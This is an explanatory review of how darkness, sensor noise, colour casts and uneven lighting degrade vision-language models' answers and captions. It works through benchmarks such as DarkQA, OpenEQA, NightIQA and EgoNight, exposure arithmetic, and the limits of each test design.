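# How lighting changes affect vision-language models

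## How vision-language models read images, and what unfamiliar lighting is

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and some text as input and either scores how well the two match or writes text about the image. People use VLMs to caption photographs and answer written questions about them (visual question answering, or VQA), and increasingly use them in driving and surveillance systems. The models learn from very large collections of images, most of which appear to show well-lit scenes. Everyday cameras also record dusk, headlight glare, orange street lamps and hard shadows. On such images, a VLM may name the wrong object or describe something that is not there. How often this happens depends on how the light changed the image, and reported error rates also depend heavily on how the tester chose the lighting.

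### From image to text

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, an embedding. A small network, the projector, converts the patch embeddings into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted patches together with the question and produces an answer piece by piece. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole chain in one line:

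$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the projector and $f$ the language model. The term $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ is the embedded words of the question, and the square brackets join the two sequences end to end. In their system the encoder has about 400 million parameters, the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion, so the part that handles light has less than 0.1% of the parameters.

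Many VLMs also share the same encoders. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the most popular, and a weakness to some kind of light in one of them could appear in many VLMs. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, built its open Qwen3-VL models on SigLIP-2. A two-layer projector merges each two-by-two block of patch features into one unit, and further connections carry features from three depths of the encoder into the first layers of the language model. The team first trained only the projector and then trained all the parts together, so a finished model's encoder may not behave exactly like the public SigLIP-2.

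The language model in this design never receives the pixels. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) argues that encoders such as CLIP keep high-level meaning but discard texture and fine spatial detail. Lee and colleagues studied where recognition happens in their system, mainly using a picture of a dog on grass. A simple classifier on the projector's output already separated object from background with a score of 0.96 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), and the 78 layers of the language model added at most 0.03. If that holds more widely, when an encoder turns a dark patch into the wrong concept, the language model receives that concept and has little besides its general expectations to correct it.

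Some newer models drop the visual encoder and feed projected image patches straight into the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) predict in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* that such models will match the usual design at training budgets far below those of current flagships, though matching it on captioning and on reading text in images will take much more training. Their comparison covers training efficiency, so it doesn't show whether these models handle unfamiliar lighting better.

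### How a small shift flips a label

The effect of lighting is easiest to follow in CLIP, a family of models that embeds images and texts in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step used 32,768 pairs, moving the embeddings of true pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The only change they made to the training images was a random square crop. They did not vary brightness or colour artificially, so whatever tolerance the original CLIP has for lighting came from the photographs it was trained on.

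The trained model can label images without further training on the label set, which is zero-shot classification. The user writes each candidate label as a text such as "A photo of a cat", and the model compares the image with every text:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,s\cos(v,\,t_c)}}{\sum_j e^{\,s\cos(v,\,t_j)}}$$

The image embedding is $v$, the embedding of label $c$ is $t_c$, and the cosine measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The scale $s$ widens the differences between the cosines before the softmax (the fraction above) turns them into probabilities that sum to one. CLIP learns $s$ during training. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100, and *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses that value in the rule.

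In an example with invented numbers, a photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.28 to the cat label and 0.25 to the dog label. At a scale of 100, the scores are 28 and 25, and the probability of cat is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, about 95%. Someone then relights the photograph, and the similarities become 0.25 for cat and 0.26 for dog. The probability of cat falls to $1/(1+e^{1})$, about 27%, and the model outputs "dog". Neither similarity changed by more than 0.03, but at this scale every 0.01 of difference between them multiplies the odds by $e$, roughly 2.7. The model gives the wrong label a probability of 73%, so a user looking at that number has no obvious warning of the error.

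A VLM that writes sentences also applies a softmax, but over possible next words instead of a fixed list of labels. "Cat" and "dog" can still have similarly high probabilities.

### Four ways light changes an image

In low light, the well-known case, the sensor collects few photons, dark regions come out nearly black, and random noise makes up a larger share of the recorded signal. Low-light photographs still vary widely. In *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, Loh and Chan (2018) gathered 7,363 of them and sorted them into ten types. These range from scenes with hardly any visible detail to rooms with a bright window, and one type consists of daylight photographs whose subject is in shadow.

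Too much light erases detail in the bright parts of an image. Ordinary image files store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so a white wall, a cloud and a headlamp that all reach 255 become the same white. Photographers call this clipping, and editing the file afterwards cannot recover the lost detail. Glare often occurs alongside clipping, because light from a bright source scatters in the lens and makes the area around the source look paler.

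A colour cast shifts the whole scene towards the colour of the lamp. *ThinkingVLA* (2026), a paper on robots that act on camera images and written instructions, reports trials in which a programmable LED lit the work surface in blue, red, pink, green or warm white. Every method in the comparison did notably worse on the two tasks that require picking out particular blocks. Software can undo a mild cast by rescaling the colour channels, but not a strong one, because under a deep red lamp blue and black paint both reflect almost no light and the camera records both as black.

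Lighting can also be uneven. Sunlight is roughly white and parallel, so by day the brightness changes in a picture mostly follow the textures of objects. At night, as *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation in the Dark* (2024) explains, lamps create peaks of brightness that overwhelm those textures. An edge in the picture may then mark the boundary of a lit area rather than an object. Shadows cause the same confusion at noon. No single exposure setting fixes uneven light, because a setting that preserves detail in the bright areas loses it in the dark ones.

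A wet street at night can have all four at once. Simulators can vary them separately. For example, the robot benchmark *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) has independent controls for light colour, light direction, the strength of highlights and the presence of shadows. Photographs of real scenes seldom allow this, so a result labelled "night" usually reflects several causes.

### Out-of-distribution lighting

Out-of-distribution (OOD) lighting is lighting that is rare or absent in a model's training images. Because training sets differ, the same street lighting can be OOD for one model and ordinary for another. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) describes lighting changes as a common source of distribution shift between training and use. Researchers can apply the term OOD strictly only if they know how the training images were lit, which they rarely do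 for web-scale collections.

*SNAP* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025) comes closest to showing what lighting is common in image datasets. It searched 13 common datasets, which together list 1.3 billion images, for the settings that cameras write into image files. Only 3.3% of the images had all three exposure settings (shutter speed, aperture and sensor sensitivity). In LAION-400M, a large web collection used to train CLIP-type models, only 1.4% did. Most images also lacked tags for lighting and white balance. Of the photographs with usable records, 72% were taken with some form of automatic exposure, and the settings mostly suggested well-lit rooms and outdoor scenes.

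That is real evidence, but it covers an unusual minority of images. Nearly half of the 44.7 million usable records come from two of the datasets, drawn from Flickr and Wikipedia, whose contributors may take different kinds of photographs from those on the rest of the web. Sorting by time of day does not help much either, because timestamps on social-network photographs are often wrong, missing or not set to local time (*What Time Tells Us?*, 2025).

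Researchers have counted dark images directly in smaller collections. Loh and Chan found that low-light images make up about 0.23% of COCO, 0.03% of ImageNet and 1.34% of PASCAL VOC, three standard sets of labelled photographs. *Day2Dark* (2022) used average brightness to class 4.4% of the videos in Kinetics-400 and 1.9% of those in EPIC-Kitchens as dark. Even *FOCUS* (2021), a set of about 21,000 pictures of familiar objects that deliberately covers uncommon settings, has roughly 18,400 day images and 1,000 night images.

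Web-scale sets might differ from these in either direction. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), OpenAI chose CLIP's training pairs by the words in their captions, while LAION's creators kept pairs whose image and text an earlier CLIP model scored as similar. Neither rule selects images by lighting. If dark pictures match their captions less closely, the LAION filter would have removed a larger share of them, but that is a guess. Even if only 1% of LAION-400M were dark, that would still be four million images.

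Most training photographs are probably well lit, but that doesn't mean a particular model was trained without night scenes. Papers tend to overlook this distinction. *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) refers to out-of-distribution (OOD) illumination without measuring the lighting in any model's training data. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models across Distribution Shifts and Augmentations* (Verma, Saeidi and colleagues) treats images with added blur and noise as OOD in the same way. A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that an image is OOD, because a nearly black photograph is hard for any viewer to read, however practiced. In most of this literature, OOD is an assumption about the training data, though often a reasonable one.

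### Three kinds of test

Tests of natural variation use photographs taken under different real conditions. Some researchers collect them from the web, as Loh and Chan did. Others control the scene, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos did when they photographed objects in a blacked-out room under two light levels, roughly an overcast day and twilight, with hundreds of combinations of camera settings. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a protocol in which the camera photographs each sample under each lighting condition, five times on automatic exposure and also with 27 fixed combinations of settings.

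This is the only kind of test that can estimate how often a model will fail in use, and it can do so only if its mix of photographs matches what the camera will take in use. The SNAP images don't meet this condition because they are spread evenly over the camera settings, so extreme exposures that an automatic camera would seldom produce count as much as good ones. The test set-up can also affect the results. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in an attempt to recreate one photographed benchmark, chosen camera settings no longer had an advantage over automatic exposure. One possible reason is that the camera may have set its exposure for the white page around each printed picture, leaving the picture too dark.

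In simulated degradation, software alters an existing image. Lee and colleagues changed the brightness, colour saturation and noise of the pictures in MMMU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Moderate changes caused no clear overall loss of accuracy, but multiplying brightness by 12 lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points. Because the underlying picture and the question stay the same, the drop is clearly due to the alteration, and testers can find the level at which accuracy starts to fall. The result does not show how often a camera would produce such an image, and multiplying stored pixel values does not reproduce everything that brighter light does to a scene and a sensor.

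A worst-case search tries many lightings of a picture to find the one that hurts a model most. Liu and colleagues used relighting software to place three virtual lamps in each picture and searched for up to 200 rounds, with 20 candidate lightings per round. On 300 COCO images, one CLIP model, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, scored 97% on the originals, 71% under randomly placed lamps and 46% under the lamps that the search found, so searching lowered the score by 25 points more than random placement did. The 46% shows that damaging lighting exists for many pictures and that a search of up to 4,000 trials per picture can find it. Neither the 46% nor the 71% is an estimate of how often a model fails on the street, because lighting there isn't chosen by a search, random virtual lamps are not a sample of real evenings, and the relighting software can alter more than the light.

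### Measures

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is easy to measure when the model picks from a list but harder when it answers in free text. Kotseruba and Tsotsos asked for one word or one number and often got explanations instead. Simple rules cleaned up nearly 80% of the answers, and the researchers went through the rest by hand. When the question was what the objects were, they accepted "three cups" even if there weren't three. Accuracy should also be compared with the model's score without images. In the MMMU-Pro tests, the model scored 62.9% with the images and 41.9% without them, so the 17.5 points lost at extreme brightness were most of the 21 points the images had added.

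For captions, many researchers use overlap with descriptions that people wrote. *CIDEr* (2014) introduced the best-known score of this type. It counts short word sequences in the caption, gives more weight to those that are rare across the whole dataset, and compares the result with each of $m$ human captions:

$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(c, S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g_n(c),\, g_n(s_j)\big)$$

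Here $g_n(c)$ holds the weighted counts of the $n$-word sequences in caption $c$, and $g_n(s_j)$ holds those of the human caption $s_j$. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) adopted a variant, CIDEr-D, whose scores are harder to inflate by padding captions or repeating words. Word overlap is poorly suited to measuring the effects of lighting, because a caption that swaps "dog" for "cat" can keep most of its matching words. A caption that correctly adds "in near darkness" also gains nothing if the human captions describe the original, well-lit image.

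Alternatively, another language model can judge the answers. Verma and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B the correct answer and the VLM's answer and asked whether the two were consistent. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score captions and answers. A judge model can recognize a correct answer that is worded differently, but it makes mistakes, and its scores are hard to interpret. For example, captions from the VLM LLaVA-1.5 scored only 78.6% on the unaltered images. Drops in score between lighting conditions are meaningful when the judge and instructions stay the same, but scores from papers that use different judges should not be compared.

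## What darkness and sensor noise do to answers

A wrong answer about a night photograph may be due to the darkness or to the sensor noise that comes with it. In *DarkEQA*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that separates the two causes. They renamed it DarkQA in a 2026 revision.

DarkQA has about 9,400 questions on 3,911 pictures of rooms. Each picture comes in a well-lit original and ten dark versions, one with and one without sensor noise at each of five levels of darkness. The questions and correct answers are the same for every version.

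### The questions

The pictures show 52 homes from HM3D-Sem, a collection of 3D scans of real buildings with labelled objects. In each home a person steered a virtual camera around the rooms, and the researchers took frames at regular intervals. A program then used fixed rules to write questions from the scan's labels and distances. The questions ask what kind of room the picture shows, whether the room suits a purpose such as sleeping, whether a certain object is present, what colour an object is, and which object is closest to the camera. For the closest-object questions, the program skipped pictures in which the two nearest objects were almost equally far from the camera. No VLM helped write the questions, so the answer key doesn't contain a model's mistakes.

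The model gets a short list of possible answers and must choose exactly one. This makes scoring simple, but the model can't reply that the answer isn't visible, which is the most sensible response to a nearly black picture.

The answer key also stays the same at every darkness level. If the scan has a cushion on the sofa, "yes" is the correct answer even when no person could find the cushion in the image. In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in their own simulated night scenes by having people judge whether the human figure was discernible in a sample of images. Without such labels, a low DarkQA score at the darkest levels could mean either that the model missed visible evidence or that there was none to see.

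### The exposure arithmetic

Exposure value (EV) measures the light reaching the sensor, and each step down halves it. DarkQA darkens images at five levels, by 2, 4, 6, 7.5 and 9 EV. At the darkest level, the simulated sensor receives 1/512 of the original light.

Dividing the numbers in an image file by 512 would give the wrong result, because those numbers are not proportional to light. Image files use a curve that reserves many of the 256 available values for dark tones, where people notice small differences. The simulation therefore first undoes the curve by raising each pixel value (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) to the power 2.2, which gives a number proportional to light. It then multiplies by $2^{-\Delta EV}$, where $\Delta EV$ is the number of steps down, and reapplies the curve:

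$$x' = \left(2^{-\Delta EV}\, x^{2.2}\right)^{1/2.2} = 2^{-\Delta EV/2.2}\; x$$

A mid-grey pixel with a stored value of 128 is 0.502 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising that to the power 2.2 gives 0.22, so this grey reflects about 22% as much light as white. Darkening the image by 4 EV cuts the light to 1/16 of that, or 0.0137. Raising this to the power 1/2.2 gives 0.142, a stored value of about 36. Darkening by 9 EV instead gives a stored value of about 7.5.

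| Level | EV below original | Light remaining | A pixel of 128 becomes | White (255) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0 | all | 128 | 255 |
| L1 | 2 | 1/4 | 68 | 136 |
| L2 | 4 | 1/16 | 36 | 72 |
| L3 | 6 | 1/64 | 19 | 39 |
| L4 | 7.5 | 1/181 | 12 | 24 |
| L5 | 9 | 1/512 | 7.5 | 15 |

The right-hand side of the formula shows that, without noise, the procedure multiplies every stored value by the same constant, much as a brightness slider does. The ratios between pixels stay the same, so edges, textures and colours remain in the image but are fainter. Rounding to whole numbers removes some detail. At 9 EV, the range from black to white shrinks to the 16 values from 0 to 15, and original values from 111 to 127 all become 7. A pale stripe on a slightly paler wall may vanish, but the outline of a dark sofa against that wall should remain.

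Vision encoders respond less strongly to faint contrasts than to ordinary ones, which limits how much a VLM can recover from the noise-free pictures. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025), Cai, Yin and colleagues measured the angle between an image encoder's features for a plain grey field and its features for the same field with a striped pattern. They varied the brightness of the field and the contrast of the stripes. As the field got darker, every encoder they tested became less sensitive to the stripes, and the loss was faster than in human vision, particularly for OpenCLIP. Rounding can't be the reason, because the researchers modified the encoders to accept fractional pixel values. They suggest that the training photographs were presumably mostly well exposed and had little information in their dark regions.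 This fits the scarcity of dark images in the datasets where researchers have counted them.

Darkening alone can be fairly harmless. In *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), strong darkening in software lowered the accuracy of nine open models on MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, by an average of only 1.6 percentage points.

### Sensor noise

To make the noisy versions, Park and colleagues needed to add noise where it arises in a camera, at the sensor, before any processing. Their program reverses the camera's processing by undoing the tone curve, colour correction and white balance, and rearranging the picture into the grid of separate red, green and blue measurements that a sensor records. It adds four kinds of noise to this grid, then reapplies the processing, darkening the image along the way.

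Shot noise comes from light itself. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects $\lambda$ of them on average will vary by about $\sqrt{\lambda}$ from one exposure to the next. The variation relative to the signal is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

which increases as the light decreases. Suppose that in good light each pixel on a white wall registers 10,000 photons and each pixel on a slightly darker curtain registers 9,000. The random variation is about 100, so the difference of 1,000 is obvious. With a hundredth of the light, the counts are 100 and 90 and the variation is about 10, as large as the difference. Two single pixels can no longer show where the curtain ends. Averaging over a hundred pixels reduces the variation to about 1, and the curtain reappears as a large shape, but its weave and its folds do not. (The photon counts are invented, but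 the square-root rule is standard.)

Read noise comes from the electronics that measure each pixel. DarkQA draws it from a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common, so some pixels end up far too bright or too dark. DarkQA also adds a constant offset to each colour channel, which tints the picture. Row noise shifts all the pixels in a row by the same amount and leaves faint horizontal bands. Quantization noise is the rounding error from turning a continuous voltage into a whole number, which is at most half a step in either direction.

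Noise does further damage because it changes the ratios between pixel values, which plain darkening preserves. A clean dark image can be brightened back to the original, apart from rounding errors, but brightening a noisy image amplifies the noise as much as the signal. Some kinds of noise also create patterns that could be mistaken for content. A band of row noise looks like an edge, and a colour offset that is barely visible in a bright picture can be larger than the actual colour values of a dark object.

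The simulation's noisy levels are hard to match to real conditions. In a camera, shot noise gets worse relative to the signal with each halving of the light. Park and colleagues describe their noise as depending on the level, but their formulas draw its strength from the same ranges at every level. For shot noise, the program simulates a capture with 100 to 300 times less light (6.6 to 8.2 EV), amplifies the result back to its original brightness, and only then darkens it for the level. Taken literally, the formulas make the noisy 2 EV picture much grainier than a real photograph taken with a quarter of the light, and the 9 EV picture slightly less grainy than it should be. The noisy series would then mainly show the effect of darkening an already grainy picture.

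### The check against real photographs

Park and colleagues compared their simulation with real pairs of indoor photographs, taken in normal and low light with the Intel RealSense D435i depth camera. They darkened each normal-light photograph with and without simulated noise, and measured how close each result came to the real dark photograph.

Adding simulated noise to the darkened images made them only slightly more similar overall to real ones. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a score in decibels based on the average squared difference between pixels, rose from 25.39 to 26.06, which corresponds to a reduction of about 14% in that squared difference. A structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, rose from 0.757 to 0.785. The match to the statistical distribution of real noise improved much more. The divergence between the simulated and real distributions, which is zero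 for a perfect match, fell from 14.8 with plain darkening to 3.3 with simulated noise.

This is good evidence that the noisy images are more realistic than ones that are only darkened, at least for that camera. It doesn't show that a VLM would make the same mistakes on real photographs, because the check compared images, not answers. The simulation also assumes that the camera's exposure and amplification stay fixed in the dark. Most cameras would increase one or the other, making the photograph brighter than DarkQA's but blurred or grainy. DarkQA also dims the whole room evenly, whereas a real home at night usually has a lamp, a screen or a lit doorway in view.

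### How far accuracy falls

Park and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and six open VLMs from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen-VL families, with about 7 to 32 billion parameters. Every model's accuracy fell as the images got darker, and the curves had similar shapes. GPT-4o scored highest throughout. Accuracy fell further on noisy images than on equally dark images without noise. Using software to brighten and clean the images first improved accuracy at the two darkest levels but reduced it at the milder ones.

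Choosing at random from the answer lists would score 33.35%. Some models score around 30 to 35% at 7.5 and 9 EV, so a model that gets a third of the questions right in near darkness may be getting no useful information from the image. Park and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a blind baseline, giving it the question and the answer list but no image. At 9 EV, some of the VLMs scored below this baseline.

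GPT-4 may be better at guessing what homes contain than the language models inside the open VLMs, some of which are quite small, so this comparison doesn't establish that the dark image was worse than no image. Running each VLM on the same questions without a picture would be a cleaner control. Saxena and colleagues included such a control in their tests.

The results for separate question types make the stronger conclusion more plausible. Most types declined steadily, but room type fell below blind GPT-4 at 9 EV, and colour did so at both 7.5 and 9 EV. Poor guessing alone would not obviously explain why colour fell below blind GPT-4 first, but a dark picture does give misleading evidence about colour.

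### Wrong answers in the dark

Park and colleagues looked at the errors of one model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, at the darkest level. When asked whether an object was present, the model answered "no" for 89.36% of the objects that were there (its false-negative rate) and "yes" for 4.96% of those that were absent (its false-positive rate).

For this model and this kind of question, the usual error was missing objects that were present, although a common worry about VLMs is that they invent things when an image is hard to see. The model said "yes" to about 10.6% of the objects that were present and 5% of those that were absent. With no visual information the two rates would be about equal, so a little got through. If half the questions concerned present objects, the model would be right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

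The yes-or-no format may exaggerate the pattern. Someone looking into a dark room who had to answer "Is there a cushion in the image?" would probably also say no, meaning that they can't see one. The model was limited to the same two answers, so readers can't tell from a "no" whether it detected a sofa without a cushion or couldn't detect the sofa at all.

On questions with longer answer lists, the model gave the same answer most of the time. It called 67.0% of the rooms "living room", although only 32.4% of them were. It gave "black" as the colour of 87.7% of the objects, although only 15.0% were black. It could therefore get at most 27.3% of the colour questions right, even if it recognized every black object (15.0%) and was right every time it named another colour (12.3%).

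At 9 EV a white pillow has a stored value of about 15 out of 255, which is close to black on most screens, so "black" is a reasonable description of the pixels. But the question is about the object, and answering it requires allowing for the dim light, as people do when they call a shirt white at dusk. Without noise, the darkened pixels in many cases keep enough colour information to do this. For example, a brown surface with red, green and blue values of 150, 100 and 50 becomes roughly 9, 6 and 3, which keeps the proportions of brown. Noise and a colour offset may hide those small differences.

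Park and colleagues draw an analogy with human vision, in which the colour-sensitive cells of the eye also work poorly in the dark. Only the outcome is similar, because an encoder receives its three colour channels in the same way at every brightness. It would be useful to know whether other models collapse onto the same answers, since a VLM with different training might favour "bedroom" or report cushions in every scene.

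### People and GPT-4o on the same questions

Multiple-choice questions about single frames are an artificial task, so Park and colleagues also darkened the images in an existing open-ended test. Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues (2024), in *OpenEQA*, collected questions that people wrote after watching a tour of a building, such as where something is or whether a door is open. The model sees frames from the tour and answers in its own words. A language model then compares each answer with one written by a person and gives it a mark $\sigma_i$ from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct). Over $N$ questions the score is

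$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\sigma_i - 1}{4} \times 100\%$$

so an answer marked 3 earns half credit. The marks agree closely with human judgement. On 300 answers the rank correlation between the two was 0.909, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Park and colleagues applied their noisy darkening to the part of this test that uses HM3D homes. GPT-4o scored 75.0 on the original images, 72.4 at 4 EV and 66.8 at 7.5 EV. People scored 85.1, 74.2 and 50.7. They led GPT-4o by about ten points on the original images and two at 4 EV, but trailed it by 16 at 7.5 EV.

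GPT-4o's decline supports Park and colleagues' main finding, as they say, that low light harms VLMs. The human scores are more surprising, because they weaken the idea that models fail in the dark where people would manage. For several reasons, however, they can't show that GPT-4o sees better in the dark than people do.

Guessing may have helped the model. Many questions about homes have likely answers, and GPT-4 scores 35.5 on the HM3D questions without any images, according to the supplement to *OpenEQA* (2024). When a model replies that it can't answer, the standard procedure in *OpenEQA* substitutes an answer from a language model without images. GPT-4V, the predecessor of GPT-4o, declined to answer 12% of the time, and the substitution raised its score from 46.7 to 49.5. If Park and colleagues kept that step, GPT-4o would have received some credit for questions it declined, while a person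 who wrote "too dark to see" would have received none.

A rough calculation shows how much guessing could matter. Suppose that at 7.5 EV people did as well as before on questions where they could see the answer, and scored nothing on the rest. The fall from 85.1 to 50.7 then means that they couldn't see the answer to about 40% of the questions. If they had guessed on those as well as blind GPT-4 does on average, they would have gained about 14 points and reached 65, close to GPT-4o's 66.8. So guessing could account for most of the model's lead in the dark. It explains less of the difference in how far scores fell, since even with the extra points people would have dropped by 20, against 8 for GPT-4o. Some people probably did guess, in which case the calculation overstates the effect. Testing GPT-4o on these questions with no images, and telling people to guess, would largely settle how much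 guessing matters.

Viewing conditions are another possible cause. A model reads pixel values directly from the file, so a value of 12 reaches it as reliably as a value of 120. A person has to see the picture on a screen. If the screen's brightest white is 400 candelas per square metre, as Cai and colleagues assume, then white darkened by 7.5 EV emits about 2.2, and in a lit office reflections on the glass could easily hide the picture. Someone standing in the dark room itself could move around, and their eyes would adapt over several minutes. The human score therefore measures how well people see very dark pictures, which is a different task from seeing in the dark.

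Finally, the human baseline may come from a different group. The well-lit score of 85.1 is the same as the human score on the HM3D questions in *OpenEQA*, so Park and colleagues may have reused it. Their own human study covered 32 of the HM3D homes. If the people or questions differed, that could explain part of the 34-point drop.

Cai and colleagues found that encoders lost contrast sensitivity faster than people, which seems to suggest the opposite. But they measured the faintest stripes an observer can detect, and most questions about a home depend on large objects. They also did not test GPT-4o's encoder. A model could well be worse than people at detecting faint patterns and still better at answering questions about a dark file, especially when it sees many frames of the same room and can make good guesses.

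### Newer models

The models in DarkQA are old by late-2026 standards. *NightIQA* (Tian, Yi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on newer ones. The team took 1,769 real photographs at night in natural, urban and indoor settings, and deliberately introduced faults such as underexposure, noise and camera shake. Most of their multiple-choice questions are about picture quality, but 99 ask what the scene shows. On those, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 89.9%, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 88.9%, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini 83.8% and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 72.7%. GPT-4o scored 81.8%, and guessing would give about 25%.

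These scores are far above the near-chance results at DarkQA's darkest levels, which suggests that typical night photographs keep much more visible detail than images of a room dimmed by 9 EV. With only 99 questions, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so most of the differences between the models could be due to chance. The selection of questions may also have favoured the models. Four VLMs drafted the image labels, and the researchers kept only those that at least three agreed on, before people corrected the results. Scenes that VLMs find hard to read may therefore have been less likely to become questions.

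The same models did worse when asked what was wrong with a picture and how severe the problem was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 73.3% on these questions and GPT-5 Mini scored 66.6%. A model may therefore recognize a dark street but misjudge how poor the image is.

Tian and colleagues did not pair their night pictures with daytime versions, so their scores don't measure how much the darkness reduced accuracy. They mostly tested the smaller and cheaper models in each company's range. Neither they nor Park and colleagues tested the strongest models of 2026, and it is still unknown how much accuracy those models would lose across DarkQA's exposure levels.

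## Ordinary brightness changes and real night scenes

Everyday lighting is usually milder than a room dimmed by 9 EV, and nobody has chosen it to make a model fail. Researchers have studied its effects by editing ordinary photographs and by filming real places at night. The night footage is closer to what a camera records in use, but it is easier to misinterpret because night and day pictures usually differ in much more than lighting.

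### Captions under edited brightness

In *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025) measured how lighting changes, blur and compression affect captions from eight open models in the BLIP, SmolVLM, LLaVA and PaliGemma families. They used images from Flickr30k, whose 1,000 test photographs show everyday scenes, and from NoCaps, which covers a wider range of objects. They scored each caption by its word overlap with human captions and by its similarity in meaning, calculated as the cosine similarity between caption embeddings from another model.

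For lighting, they planned a gamma adjustment, which raises each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) to a power. They gave a range of 0.3 to 1.5 for $\gamma$ but didn't say whether the power is $\gamma$ or $1/\gamma$, and software differs on this. At 0.3, a mid-grey of 128 becomes about 26 if the power is $1/\gamma$, roughly the effect of darkening by 5 EV, but brightens to 207 if the power is $\gamma$. Black and white don't change under either convention, so a white, lit window in a darkened room stays as bright as before.

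The abstract lists lighting variation among the conditions tested, but the results table has no row for brightness or gamma. The study therefore doesn't show how much caption quality drops when only the lighting changes.

It does have results for noise and blur, which often accompany darkness. On Flickr30k, BLIP-2's similarity score fell from 0.65 to 0.47 under the strongest random noise, and SmolVLM2's fell from 0.66 to 0.36 under the strongest motion blur. The table uses a different model for each strength of noise, so it doesn't show how any one model declines as noise increases. At least one figure also looks wrong. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli give PaliGemma 2 a similarity of 0.63 on pixelated images, higher than its score on clean images from either dataset (0.53 and 0.59).

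The evidence on edited brightness is stronger for multiple-choice questions than for captions. In VLM-RobustBench, strong darkening reduced average multiple-choice accuracy only slightly. Caption accuracy might fall more, since a caption usually mentions several details and any of them can be wrong, but this is a guess.

### The same walk by day and by night

For *EgoNight*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) made pairs of first-person videos that follow the same route in daylight and in the dark. For 50 of the pairs, a person steered a virtual camera through a computer-generated home at walking speed, and software rendered the walk twice with different lighting. The two versions match frame by frame.

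Another 20 pairs of day and night videos come from flats, offices, shops and streets in Sofia, Bulgaria. A person wearing a camera on their forehead recorded the day version first. At night, the same person played that video on a phone while walking and copied the speed, direction of view and actions. Each pair took two to three hours to make.

Eight of the twelve question types use the same questions and answers for the day and night clips. GPT-4.1 described the night clip, wrote questions about it, and took the answers from the day clip, where details are easier to see. People then checked every question and answer. The tested models gave open-ended answers, which GPT-4.1 graded. People reviewed 300 of these grades and agreed with 96%.

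At night, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered about 31% of the questions correctly, and the best open model, InternVL3-8B, answered 20% correctly. On the shared questions, the ten models' average accuracy was 32.8% lower at night than by day for the rendered videos and 25.0% lower for the filmed ones.

Zhang and colleagues don't say whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the daytime score. The ten models averaged about 17% on the rendered night videos, which implies a daytime average of roughly 26% if the decline is a share, or roughly 50% if it is in points. The models clearly did worse at night in either case, but the size of the drop is hard to compare with results from other tests.

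The choice of questions probably made the gap larger. GPT-4.1 was told to write questions that would be more challenging in low light, so a random sample of the questions people ask about a room would likely show a smaller gap. But GPT-4.1 wrote its questions from the night clip, which would have excluded anything it couldn't see there at all.

In a second test, which had no written questions, the models saw a ten-second clip and had to pick which of ten candidate clips showed the same place. When all the clips were daytime ones, GPT-4.1 picked correctly 75.6% of the time for the rendered homes and 92.5% for the Sofia footage. When it had to match a night clip to daytime candidates, its accuracy fell to 54.1% and 84.5%. Part of this drop comes from the test's design rather than from darkness. In the all-daytime version, the correct candidate is almost the same footage, shifted by 10 to 20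 frames, so the model can look for a near-identical picture.

### Which questions suffer most

By day, the models were better at recognizing objects, reading text and recalling the order of rooms than at counting or giving directions. At night, their accuracy fell more on the first three tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that counting and giving directions rely less on light because they rely more on context and on how the video unfolds.

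Counting and navigation may also have declined less because the models already scored low on them in daylight, which would have left little room to fall. On the rendered night videos, the models averaged only 12% on directions and 16% on counting. The results therefore suggest that object and text recognition decline the most, but they are weak evidence that darkness has little effect on counting and navigation.

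In the published examples, models missed or misidentified details when the lighting changed. One model read the price of milk (4.20 leva) in a daytime video of a Sofia shop, but at night it replied that the image was too dark. In a home under strong red light, a model counted three doors instead of five. Another model correctly reported a sink in a hallway by day but called it a shelving unit at night.

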